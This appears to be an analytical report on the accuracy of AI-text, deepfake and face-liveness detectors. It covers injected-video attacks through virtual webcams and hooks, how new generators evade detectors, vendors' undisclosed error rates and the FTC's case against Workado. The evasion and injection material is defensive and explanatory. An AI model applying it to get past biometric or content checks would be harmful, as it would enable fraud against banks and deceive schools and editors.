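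The study measured only wrongful rejections and included no attacks, but Howard and colleagues point out that wrongful rejections and missed attacks are connected in practice. Nearly everyone who uses a bank's app is genuine, so the bank will hear complaints about rejections long before anyone notices a missed attack. If the bank responds by loosening the threshold, attacks become easier for all attackers, including those in good light. A low APCER measured at the vendor's original setting would then no longer apply.

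### Injected video

The APCERs above do not apply to deepfakes that never pass in front of a camera. *ISO/IEC's Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25456, refers to nine points where someone can attack a biometric system. ISO/IEC 30107 deals with the first, the camera. An injection attack happens at the second, where the attacker replaces the captured image before the software extracts features from it. iBeta's testers put fakes in front of a phone, so their 1,500 failed attempts do not show whether an attacker could succeed by using software to feed the app a video file.

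Good presentation attack detection may push criminals towards injection. According to Biometric Update, Kévin Carta, director of the French test laboratory CLR Labs, told an industry meeting that leading liveness systems easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Ngan and colleagues note that an app on a personal phone or computer cannot readily distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. Identy.io, whose product stopped every presented attack in the 2025 round, calls injection the growing threat.

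CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is the first European test specification for injection attacks. CEN, a European standards body, approved it in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years, and has since published a 2026 edition. According to Biometric Update, ISO members voted in December 2024 to develop an international standard from the European text. The first draft of that standard, numbered 25456, followed in April 2025.

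The draft distinguishes the fake, such as a face-swap video, from the way the attacker delivers it, such as through a virtual webcam or a "hook". A hook is a program that intercepts the app's internal calls and changes what they return. Software can defend against these attacks by recognising signs of a deepfake in the video or signs of tampering on the device. A product that blocks virtual webcams but cannot recognise a deepfake may still accept the same video if it arrives through a hook.

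Testing is laborious because each combination of a delivery method and a species of fake counts as its own attack type. With three methods and four species, a laboratory would have twelve types to test. At 150 attempts each, as in iBeta's Level 2 test, that would be 1,800 attacks on every phone. The laboratory also rates how much effort it takes to discover a working attack and then carry it out, and uses that rating to decide whether the product passes.

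Both the European specification and the draft call for tests with genuine users, so a laboratory following them also has to measure wrongful rejections. Neither covers presentation attacks, which fall under ISO/IEC 30107-3, or the strength of any cryptographic hardware in the phone. A bank that wants evidence that a product can detect both silicone masks and injected deepfakes therefore needs two test reports.

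The draft defines a species of fake as a set made by one production method, such as deepfake videos from the same software. Videos from a new face-swap program are therefore a new species, and a product that stopped every video in a laboratory's test may not stop them.

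## Why accuracy falls against newer generators

Text and deepfake detectors struggle with new generators, just as liveness products struggle with new face-swap programs. AI companies keep releasing new models, and a vendor cannot train its detector on output that does not exist yet. The content a detector is used on therefore differs from its training or test data, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift.

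### How a new generator gets past a detector

A detector learns the features that separate genuine material from the output of the generators available when its vendor trained it. These can include words that AI models overuse or the pattern an image generator leaves when it enlarges a picture. The vendor then sets a score threshold that very few genuine items reach.

A new generator may overuse different words or enlarge pictures differently. Its output then contains fewer of the traces that raise the detector's score, so more of it falls below the threshold and the miss rate rises. The false positive rate barely changes because the genuine material is the same as before. Few customers will notice the extra misses, because people rarely complain about them.

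For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 face swaps with two programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six academic detectors on them. Miyachi and Uys quote the scores, in which the best of the six had an AUC of 0.955 on SimSwap's images but 0.759 on Inswapper's. Resizing or compressing a file can also lower accuracy. The same detector's average AUC across the two programs fell from 0.857 on the original images to 0.361, worse than guessing, after the testers shrank them.

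A vendor's published miss rate is an average over the generators in its test, and the average changes when people switch generators. Let w be each generator's share of the AI content that a customer receives and m the detector's miss rate on that generator. Then

overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of text from the generators it was trained to detect and 40 percent from a new one. If the new generator supplies a tenth of the AI text, the detector misses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 percent overall. If it supplies half, the detector misses 20.5 percent. In a school where AI writes a fifth of all essays, the share of essays correctly flagged as AI would fall from 19.8 percent before students used the new generator to 15.9 percent once it supplied half the AI text, and a head teacher might conclude that students were using AI less.

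Average accuracy also understates how easily a determined cheat can get past a detector, because someone who knows which generator it misses most often will use that one. Similarly, an attacker who finds a mask that fools a liveness product will keep using it.

### Experiments that hold generators back

Researchers measure this effect by testing a detector on generators excluded from its training data. RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, was an early large test, with more than six million AI texts from 11 generators. They found that unfamiliar generators easily fooled detectors, as did changes in how a familiar generator sampled its words. RAID's generators, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, are now obsolete, so a good score on it is weak evidence of accuracy on current models. *SnapJudge* reports that, with false positives capped at 0.1 percent, Binoculars caught 77 percent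 of the AI texts in part of RAID but 24 percent of those in MIRAGE, a 2025 benchmark. Differences in the kinds of text may explain some of that gap.

The Kazakh study, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested its detector on four generators left out of training. The detector was trained on text from two Gemini models, an open OpenAI model and Alibaba's Qwen. At a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of human writing, it caught at least 96.8 percent of the text from each of those models and from two Gemma models left out of training. Google builds Gemma with the technology behind Gemini, so the Gemma models were closely related to generators in the training set. The other two, KazLLM and Sherkala, are small models adapted to Kazakh, and the detector caught 47.1 and 62.7 percent of their text. These two rates are rough because they are based on only 85 and 75 passages, and the study can't show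 whether the models' size, their origin in Meta's Llama or their training in Kazakh caused the lower rates.

The study also tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 human-written Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT. One detector flagged 81.4 percent of them. If 5 percent of submissions were AI-written, 97 percent of its flags would fall on honest writers. Another flagged no text, human or AI. Adjusting the thresholds did not help, because when the researcher set each detector to flag 1 percent of a sample of human Kazakh, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the AI text. About a third of the human passages that the researcher checked by hand had defects, such as missing text or wording that read like machine translation, but the detectors also flagged many of the passages without defects.

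Commercial detectors did better against a new model in March 2025. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Alshammari and Rao (2025) tested six detectors on answers to 49 old questions from sites such as Quora. The answers were generated by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that had just become popular. They report the average "percent AI" score, not the share of texts flagged.

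| Detector | Average AI score, DeepSeek answers | Average human score, human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 100% | 98.2% |
| Copyleaks | 98.8% | 100% |
| QuillBot | 98.4% | 100% |
| Content Detector AI | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 8.2% | 93.7% |
| AI Text Classifier | 3.2% | 98.1% |

An average of 100 percent means GPTZero gave every answer the top score, so its true miss rate on such text was probably below 6 percent. The vendors may already have trained on DeepSeek's output by then, or that output may have resembled text from models they had trained on. OpenAI's detector, which was trained on the output of a model released in 2019, scored the DeepSeek answers as almost entirely human.

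CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea assessed 16 leading deepfake detectors and concluded that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes (CSIRO, 2025). One of them, ICT, was trained on celebrities' faces and did much worse on other people's. CSIRO's announcement gives no error rates, so it does not show how large the losses were. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is better evidence of their size, because it found that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on files from social media.

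### Which releases cause the trouble

Some new generators barely affect a detector's accuracy, while others defeat the detector almost completely. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this difference. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from them. Fourteen of the models came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, and all were released between June 2023 and August 2026.

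Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors on different selections of models and set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of the human abstracts. Detectors trained on the model being tested typically caught 99.9 percent of its rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught at least 85 percent in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6 percent, and Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, at 3.8 percent.

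Detectors transferred more reliably between models of the same period than between models of the same company. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5 percent of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, but one trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2 percent of those by GPT-5.4. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models also failed on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2 percent of its rewrites.

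Differences in vocabulary seem to explain much of this. For each pair of models, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical word frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. The larger the divergence, the worse detection carried over, with a rank correlation of −0.85 across 253 pairs. Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5 were the two models furthest from their nearest predecessors. The correlation held after the researchers allowed for the time between releases, though it does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures.

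These results suggest that many held-out-generator experiments are too easy. A detector trained on other models from the same period has already learned habits similar to those of the held-out model. *SnapJudge* held back four models one at a time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, and its detector's catch rate fell by only 4 to 7 points. When two later models came out, a larger version of the detector, under a stricter cap on false positives, went from catching 86 percent of AI prose to between 22 and 27 percent. The same may apply to the steady results that Jabarian and Imas found across four models, all current in 2025.

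### Commercial detectors and the models of 2026

Nakajima and Mizuno also sent 400 rewrites by each model to Pangram 3.3.2, the default version in September 2026. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's. It also flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. This pattern is expected when the generators are new and the human writing is familiar. A journal using Pangram to screen equal numbers of rewrites from these two models would have missed 43 percent of them.

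Pangram's miss rate did not rise steadily with the models' release dates, so a model's age alone is a poor predictor of how often Pangram misses its text. The miss rate varied by subject, from 26.5 percent in the social sciences to 45.2 percent in the health sciences.

*SnapJudge* tested the next version, Pangram 4, on harder material. An AI model was given the full source of a mathematical paper with one passage removed and asked to write the missing passage in the paper's style. The table shows the share of these passages, extracted as text from PDF files, that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed".

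| Generator | Prose caught | Proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier frontier models, average | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.1% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9% | 14.6% |

Pangram excludes mathematical prompts from its own evaluation, so the low figures for proofs do not contradict its advertised rates. The difference between the rows matters more, because the researchers changed only the generator. Each figure for the two newest models comes from about 100 passages and could be off by about eight points, but the fall on prose is almost 50 points. The test covers only scientific papers, and Pangram may do better on essays by the same models.

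A much larger test, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), gave a better result. On texts from 24 public data sets, Pangram 4.1 caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written ones and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One of the researchers works at Pangram, and vendors can train on public data sets. The 97 percent also pools generators of different ages, so the miss rate on the latest ones could still be high.

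GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appear to be the newest models for which anyone has published a commercial text detector's catch rate. Both were available by September 2026. Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, before Desai and colleagues published their paper on December 1.

### Whether new text is unfamiliar or undetectable

Accuracy could fall because the detector has not learned the patterns in the new model's text, a problem that more training can fix, or because that text is so similar to human writing that there is little difference left to detect. Sadasivan and colleagues calculated in 2023 how much the second cause could limit any detector.

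Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, the 0-to-1 measure that also sets Schnell's error floor for an ideal detector. It equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set, so its catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. At a false positive rate of x, the catch rate is therefore at most x + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under that curve is a square of area 1 with a triangle missing from one corner, and the triangle's two short sides each measure 1 − TV. This gives

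AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875. At a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, barely better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection must get harder as AI models imitate people more closely.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the TV distance depends on how much text the detector sees. Suppose a model chooses a certain kind of sentence 55 percent of the time and people choose it 45 percent of the time. A detector that sees one sentence has an AUC of 0.55. Counting these choices over 100 independent sentences raises the AUC to about 0.92, and over 400 to about 0.998. As long as any difference remains, the TV distance between samples approaches 1 as the samples grow.

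Both results are correct, and the main disagreement is over which case resembles real use. A homework answer may have only ten sentences. Sentences in one essay share a topic and a writer, so they aren't independent, and 400 of them provide less evidence than the calculation assumes. More text helps only if the detector measures the right differences between human and AI writing, and a vendor may not know what those are for a model released last week.

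The experiments so far suggest that detectors miss newer generators' text mainly because they were not trained on it. The detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4 percent of them at a false positive rate of about 1 percent, while detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8 percent. For those abstracts, TV must therefore be at least 0.96, and the ceiling on AUC is above 0.999. The calculation covers only one way of rewriting one journal's abstracts, and the ceiling might be lower for a model told to copy a particular author's style.

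### What retraining restores

Vendors respond to new generators by frequently retraining their detectors, which works to some extent. When Nakajima and Mizuno retrained detectors on each new model and all of the same company's earlier ones, the detectors typically caught 99.3 percent of the new model's rewrites. Pangram's update from version 3.3.2 to version 4 raised its catch rate on the five earlier frontier models in the *SnapJudge* test from 58 to 80 percent for prose and from 13 to 36 percent for proofs. These rates were measured on the papers' source code.

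Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of BitMind's image detector on fakes from recent generators. The AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April version. Newer training data may not explain the whole gain, because the versions may also differ in design. In a separate test on fakes made in June and July 2026, the April versions caught 92.3 percent of images and 80.0 percent of videos. That test included no genuine files, so it could not measure false alarms.

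Retraining takes time, however, and a new model can undo the accuracy gain before the next update. Pangram launched version 4 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out within about two months.

Adding a little new training data may also help only partly. *SnapJudge* added 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5 percent of the training data, and retrained its detectors. The table gives the share of passages that two of the detectors caught before and after retraining.

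| Detector and passages | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Page images, proofs | 19.9% → 75.3% | 42.7% → 59.4% |
| Page images, prose | 22.1% → 64.2% | 27.1% → 60.4% |
| Source code, proofs | 39.5% → 78.9% | 42.9% → 68.4% |
| Source code, prose | 46.5% → 53.0% | 41.5% → 42.0% |

The source-code detector hardly improved at detecting AI-written prose, and it improved less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on GPT-6 Astra despite being given three times as many Claude examples. Neither detector flagged any human-written passages in this test.

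A vendor also has to keep catching text from older models, and Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 models. When they ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any detector did, they caught 98.6 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9 percent of human abstracts. Each detector made few false alarms, but they made them on different abstracts, so the errors added up. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts but missed 33.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included examples of them. Training it on much more data did not remove the problem.

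In the Kazakh study, adding text from the two local models to the training data raised the catch rates to 76.5 percent for KazLLM and 80.0 percent for Sherkala. But at its default threshold, the retrained detector also flagged 82.2 percent of human passages cut to 50 words. Sherkala's texts are short, so the detector had apparently learned to treat shortness as a sign of AI. When the researcher corrected for length and also trained the detector on text in the Latin alphabet, the catch rates fell to 41.2 and 44.0 percent, lower than before the two models' text was added.

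General-purpose AI models may be an alternative for buyers, since they don't have to be retrained for this task. Desai and colleagues asked such models, in a plain prompt, whether a person or an AI wrote each text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the AI texts, the same as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Accuracy on 200 stories from after the models' training cutoff was at most 3.4 points lower than on older fiction.

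Distribution shift can also affect general-purpose models. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, about 50 times its rate on the older human texts. It may have misclassified four human-written articles, or correctly flagged four articles by new models that Pangram missed. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded who wrote the articles.

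### Versions and dates

An accuracy figure describes one version of a detector and the generators that existed when it was tested. Pangram first advertised 99.98 percent in December 2025, before Muse-Glimmer, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 existed. Independent results also go out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno published their results in October 2026, after Pangram had retired the version they tested, 3.3.2, on September 30. No published test measures Pangram 4 on the same Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

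The age of a test is only a rough guide to whether its result still holds. In experiments by Nakajima and Mizuno, a detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86 percent of rewrites by Qwen3.8, several releases later. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 percent of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend rechecking a detector whenever a new model comes out, and suggest comparing the new model's vocabulary with that of earlier ones to see which releases are likely to reduce accuracy. That comparison needs only a sample of the new model's text.

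Test reports need to give the detector's version as well as the test date. Alshammari and Rao date their DeepSeek test to March 2025 but identify GPTZero only by name, so a buyer cannot tell which of GPTZero's 15 models from that year gave all 49 answers the top score.

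## Why failure rates go unpublished and what regulators have done

A vendor knows which version of its detector each customer is using and can measure how often that version fails, while the customer usually has only the advertised figure. Publishing the failure rates could cost the vendor sales, and usually nobody requires the vendor to publish them.

### What a buyer can check

A school that buys a poor text detector may never find out that it is poor, because the school doesn't know which essays were AI-written. Suppose the detector flags 100 essays out of 1,000. The school would see the same 100 flags whether 100 students cheated and the detector caught them all, or 150 cheated and it caught 90 of them and accused ten innocent students. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that buyers have to take its quality on trust even after using it.

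George Akerlof explained in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example, how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know their quality and buyers don't. Suppose a well-made detector costs its vendor $8 per student and is worth $10 to a school, while a poorly made one costs $1 and is worth $4. If half the detectors on sale are poorly made and the school can't tell which, it will pay at most the average value, $7. The vendor of a well-made detector then loses at least a dollar per student and either leaves the market or lowers the detector's quality. Once schools expect only poorly made detectors, they will pay at most $4.

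The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a version of this argument in April 2025 when it announced a case against a detector vendor. Its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said misleading claims were "making it harder for legitimate providers of AI-related products to reach consumers".

Good vendors can point to outside tests, which is partly why the market for detectors has not collapsed as Akerlof's argument might suggest. Jabarian and Imas, for instance, concluded that only Pangram could keep false positives under 0.5 percent without losing its ability to catch AI text. Schools can also measure false positives themselves. A district that ran 3,000 essays from 2019 through a detector and got no flags could be fairly sure that the detector's false positive rate on such essays was below 0.1 percent. This would cost about $1,100 at the $376 per 1,000 documents that Desai and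 colleagues paid for Pangram. Misses are harder to measure, because the district would need AI-written essays that resemble what its students would hand in.

### Who bears the errors

NPR (2025) found that school districts from Utah to Ohio to Alabama spend thousands of dollars on text detectors. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity at British University Vietnam, told NPR that the tools are "not fit for purpose". He had found both false positives and false negatives in Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The district chooses and pays for the product, and a wrongly flagged student cannot switch to a competitor, so a false positive costs the vendor little unless the school complains. When Orion Newby sued over a false accusation at Adelphi University, the judge's order was against the university, and his family had already spent six figures.

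Freelance writers are in a similar position. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes editors who use detectors to weed out machine-written submissions, and writers who say the tools falsely flagged their work and who don't know why. An editor with many other submissions has little reason to find out why a piece was flagged.

Some companies can profit from false flags. Betts (2026), in *The AI Detection False Economy*, reports writing an article without AI and getting scores of 100, 78 and 42 percent AI from leading detectors. Other detectors required payment before showing a result. This is one writer's anecdote, but it shows how a worried writer becomes a potential customer. A company that sells both a detector and a rewriting tool has a stronger interest in false flags, since each one gives a writer a reason to buy the rewriting tool.

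Banks that buy liveness detectors have more reason than schools to ask for both error rates, because they bear more of the cost of errors themselves. A bank that rejects a genuine customer may lose the account, and one that accepts an impostor may have to cover the theft. Even so, the certification documents that FaceTec and ID R&D show to customers give only the results of the attacks.

### Why buyers do not read silence as bad news

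Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers with verifiable information about quality will disclose it. Suppose a laboratory has tested every detector on sale, all buyers know this, and the scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100. If no vendor published its score, buyers would assume that each product had the average score, 75. Vendors with scores above 75 would then gain by publishing. Buyers would infer that the remaining vendors averaged 62.5, so those with scores between 62.5 and 75 would publish too. This continues until only the vendor with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can assume that any vendor that doesn't publish has that score.

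The argument fails if buyers don't know that a test took place. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller with bad news can then hide among sellers that have no news. Let q be the chance, in buyers' eyes, that a given vendor has a test result. The silent vendors are a mixture of untested ones, whose products average 75, and tested ones with poor scores. A tested vendor keeps quiet if its score is lower than the average that buyers assume for this mixture. Solving for the score at which the two are equal gives

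share of tested vendors that stay silent = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that a vendor has been tested, in buyers' eyes | Tested vendors that stay silent | Score buyers assume for a silent vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only the worst | 50 |
| 99% | 9% | 55 |
| 75% | 33% | 67 |
| 33% | 45% | 72 |
| 0% | 50% | 75 |

If each of 100 vendors has a 75 percent chance of having been tested, the weakest 25 of the 75 tested vendors stay silent, along with the 25 untested ones. The weak products average about 58 and the untested ones 75, so buyers assume a score of 67 for every silent vendor, which is higher than any of the 25 weak vendors earned. Even if buyers think only one vendor in a hundred is untested, about one tested vendor in eleven can hide a poor score. The bottom row shows the case where buyers have never heard of the test, and there every vendor with a below-average score gains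 by staying silent.

The theory also assumes that a vendor cannot publish a false score. In this market any company can put "99% accurate" on its homepage, and a buyer may not be able to tell that number from a laboratory's result. A vendor with poor results can therefore advertise a better figure from its own test instead of admitting them or saying nothing.

Competitors sometimes point out what a rival has not published. GPTZero tells readers that ZeroGPT "offers no independent validation", and says that labs at Penn State have benchmarked its own detector. GPTZero has a commercial interest in this comparison, which reaches only buyers who read its website.

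### Scores without names

Even when outsiders test a product, they may not publish the vendor's name beside the score. Chandra and colleagues tested commercial detectors on the deepfakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and listed the seven companies whose models they used, but anonymised the scores "to comply with contractual agreements". The companies were partners of TrueMedia.org, the non-profit that ran the project. The paper reports that the best audio detector was 89 percent accurate, but not which company made it.

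Later tests that named vendors show how much anonymity can hide. Reality Defender, one of the seven, came first in the Purdue image test but did badly on the Podonos voice leaderboard. Anonymity also hurts good vendors, since the makers of the best models in Deepfake-Eval-2024 got no credit in the paper.

The US Department of Homeland Security published the results of its 2024 liveness tests under code names, and vendors could decide whether to reveal theirs. The American vendor ID R&D identified its product as "PAD-P9" in *Elite Performance in DHS Science & Technology Directorate Test*, which advertises "100% Attack Detection". According to the page, only four of the 21 systems met the 3 percent limit on missed attacks, and ID R&D's had the lowest rate of wrongful rejections among them, 8.5 percent.

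That rate is nearly three times the department's limit for wrongful rejections, which nine of the fifteen passive systems met. The page calls it "among the lowest rates for genuine users", but that is true only within the group of four. If one selfie in a hundred were an attack, about eight in nine rejections at that rate would be of genuine customers. Still, ID R&D published its weak figure next to its strong one, while Aware, another vendor in the department's tests, advertised only its perfect score on the most sophisticated class of attack.

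One system in the same round missed 88 percent of screen and printout attacks, and its vendor has not had to identify itself. A bank that uses this system cannot learn of the result from the published data. It also cannot infer much from a vendor's silence, because most liveness vendors may never have entered. Fifteen passive systems took part, while 45 developers had sent algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year earlier. If those 45 were the whole market and a third of them had entered, Dye's argument suggests that the weakest 45 percent of entrants would gain by staying quiet.

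Homeland Security probably gets more vendors to enter its tests by promising anonymity, and a voluntary test with few entrants provides little information about the market. But 45 developers took part in NIST's 2023 test even though NIST named them all, including those behind the 15 algorithms that missed every printed photo. The algorithms were prototypes, so a bad result may have been less embarrassing than it would be for a product on sale.

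### Access on the vendor's terms

Testers usually need the vendor's cooperation, or at least an account. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing. University researchers such as Perkins have tested it, but a journalist or rival company will find it much harder to get access.

GPTZero says Copyleaks blocked its account over its testing, but GPTZero is a competitor and there is no other evidence for the claim. GPTZero praises Originality and Pangram for giving it access, so not all detector vendors block such testing. Explicit bans on publishing results exist elsewhere in the AI industry. Luma AI, which makes video generators, bars users from publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms.

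Some researchers depend on a vendor's goodwill even when they face no formal restriction. GPTZero gave the researchers in the admissions-essay study free use of its detector. There is no sign that this influenced them, and they published false positive rates well above those GPTZero advertises. But a researcher who wants free access again has some reason to be less critical of the vendor.

Price also limited how many models Chandra and colleagues could test in full. To support a false positive rate of one in 10,000 for text, a tester must run the detector on about 30,000 human-written documents without a false positive. That would cost roughly $11,300 at the price Desai and colleagues paid for Pangram. The vendor can run the same test for little more than the cost of computing, which helps explain why vendors supply most of the evidence for very low error rates.

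### Arguments for withholding figures

Vendors have some defensible reasons for keeping failure rates private. Publishing a detector's miss rate for each generator would show cheats which generator to use, and liveness vendors face the same problem with masks and deepfake software. This argument applies to detailed miss rates but not to false positives, because knowing that a detector wrongly flags 0.49 percent of poems doesn't help anyone pass off an AI-written essay.

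Publishing a miss rate also doesn't have to reveal how to exploit the weakness. NIST warned buyers of a weakness without describing the attack when it reported that the best algorithm missed 13 percent of "undisclosed type 4" attacks. Secrecy does little to protect a detector that anyone can use online, because an attacker can try different fakes until one passes.

Another argument for not publishing error rates is that they soon go out of date, so a poor score for one version might mislead buyers about the next. But good scores go out of date too, and vendors such as Pangram have left them on their websites after releasing a new version. Putting a date and version number beside each figure would solve most of the problem.

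Some vendors publish failure rates because they think theirs are better than their rivals'. Pangram advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000 and says Turnitin advertises about one in 200. Schools worry about false accusations, so a low false positive rate helps sell a detector. This competition leads vendors to disclose mainly the errors that customers notice. A vendor can also lower its false positive rate by raising its threshold, but the detector then misses more AI text, which customers don't notice.

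Pangram has also been open about misses, though less prominently. *America Has a Pangram Problem* reports that co-founder Max Spero pointed to a test in which the detector missed about one AI text in 70. That is around 70 times the miss rate implied by the advertised 99.98 percent, although the two figures may come from different versions and texts. The article attributes part of the problem to an arms race with AI companies, which want their models to sound natural, and with the makers of humanizers.

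Public accusations can also advertise a detector, whether or not they are right. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth criticises Pangram's chief executive for using "call-out culture" to benefit the product after its detector flagged several well-known texts, including the novel *Shy Girl*. When a writer denies using AI, outsiders usually have no way to check, so a wrong accusation may not hurt the company. Requarth no longer believes that detectors are useful only for estimating how much AI text a large collection contains, but still complains that companies discount failures in real use, so buyers should be sceptical of the error rates they report.

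### What happened to vendors that published weak figures

In 2023, OpenAI published results for its own detector, the AI Text Classifier. It caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, according to OpenAI figures reported in The AI Downside's *Can AI Detectors Tell If You Used AI?* (2026), an article on a website critical of AI. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July, citing a "low rate of accuracy".

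Any school could use these two figures to work out how the classifier would perform. Among 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 81, so about three out of four accused students would be innocent. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, its accuracy would be 58.5 percent. Publishing the figures was less of a commercial risk for OpenAI than it would be for a company whose only product is a detector, because OpenAI makes its money from the models that write the text.

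Publishing an error rate can also lose a vendor customers, as Turnitin found at Vanderbilt University. Vanderbilt applied Turnitin's published false positive rate of 1 percent to its own students' papers, calculated that the software would wrongly flag hundreds of them a year, and turned the detector off. It could not have calculated this from a claim of "98 percent accuracy" alone.

### Workado's 98 percent

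Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised 98 percent accuracy. The case against it rests on documents that also show where that figure came from. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

The FTC alleges in its *Complaint* that from November 2022 to June 2024 Workado claimed accuracy rates such as "98.3%" for its AI Content Detector on its website. Workado said there that the detector could detect text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that the company had trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. In September 2023, two months after OpenAI withdrew its classifier, Workado began selling unlimited use for $49 a month.

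Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on machine-generated academic writing and had put online for anyone to download. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The FTC alleges that Workado neither trained the model further nor tested it on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted.

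The 98.3 percent came from the students' own test on academic text. They had also published much worse results from their tests of the model on other kinds of writing.

| Students' test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text caught | 53.2% |

The published test results did not protect Workado's customers, who did not know which model the company was using and so could not look these numbers up.

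The FTC mixed up the last two rows in its press release, which gives 53 percent as the detector's accuracy on general content and says that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53 percent is the catch rate. A coin toss would also flag half of all human text, and the detector apparently flagged far less. If both non-academic figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the false positive rate was about 4 percent. The complaint limits the coin-toss comparison to customers who only want to know whether a detector would spot their AI-written copy.

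On those assumptions, the students' model did somewhat better than OpenAI's withdrawn classifier on both error rates, though the two were tested on different texts. OpenAI had accurately described how weak its classifier was. Workado sold the students' model using an accuracy figure that did not apply to its customers.

Workado also made money from flagging text. On its website, it told people whose writing scored as AI, "You can then use our paraphrasing tool to fix it!" Subscribers got suggested rewrites of the flagged sentences. Workado also presented false positives as a strength, saying the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

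### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the final order against Workado, which took effect in August 2025. Under the *Decision and Order*, Workado may make a claim about how well a product detects AI-made or AI-altered content only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness.

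The definition sets no minimum sample size and doesn't mention false positives, but the record-keeping rules are more specific. Workado must keep its test data and a record of where they came from, how many items of each class they contained, and what it did to keep training texts out of the test. It must also keep its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, along with statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which count correct and incorrect verdicts for each class. The 98.3 percent figure would have failed the requirement on expected uses, because academic abstracts are a poor substitute for marketing copy.

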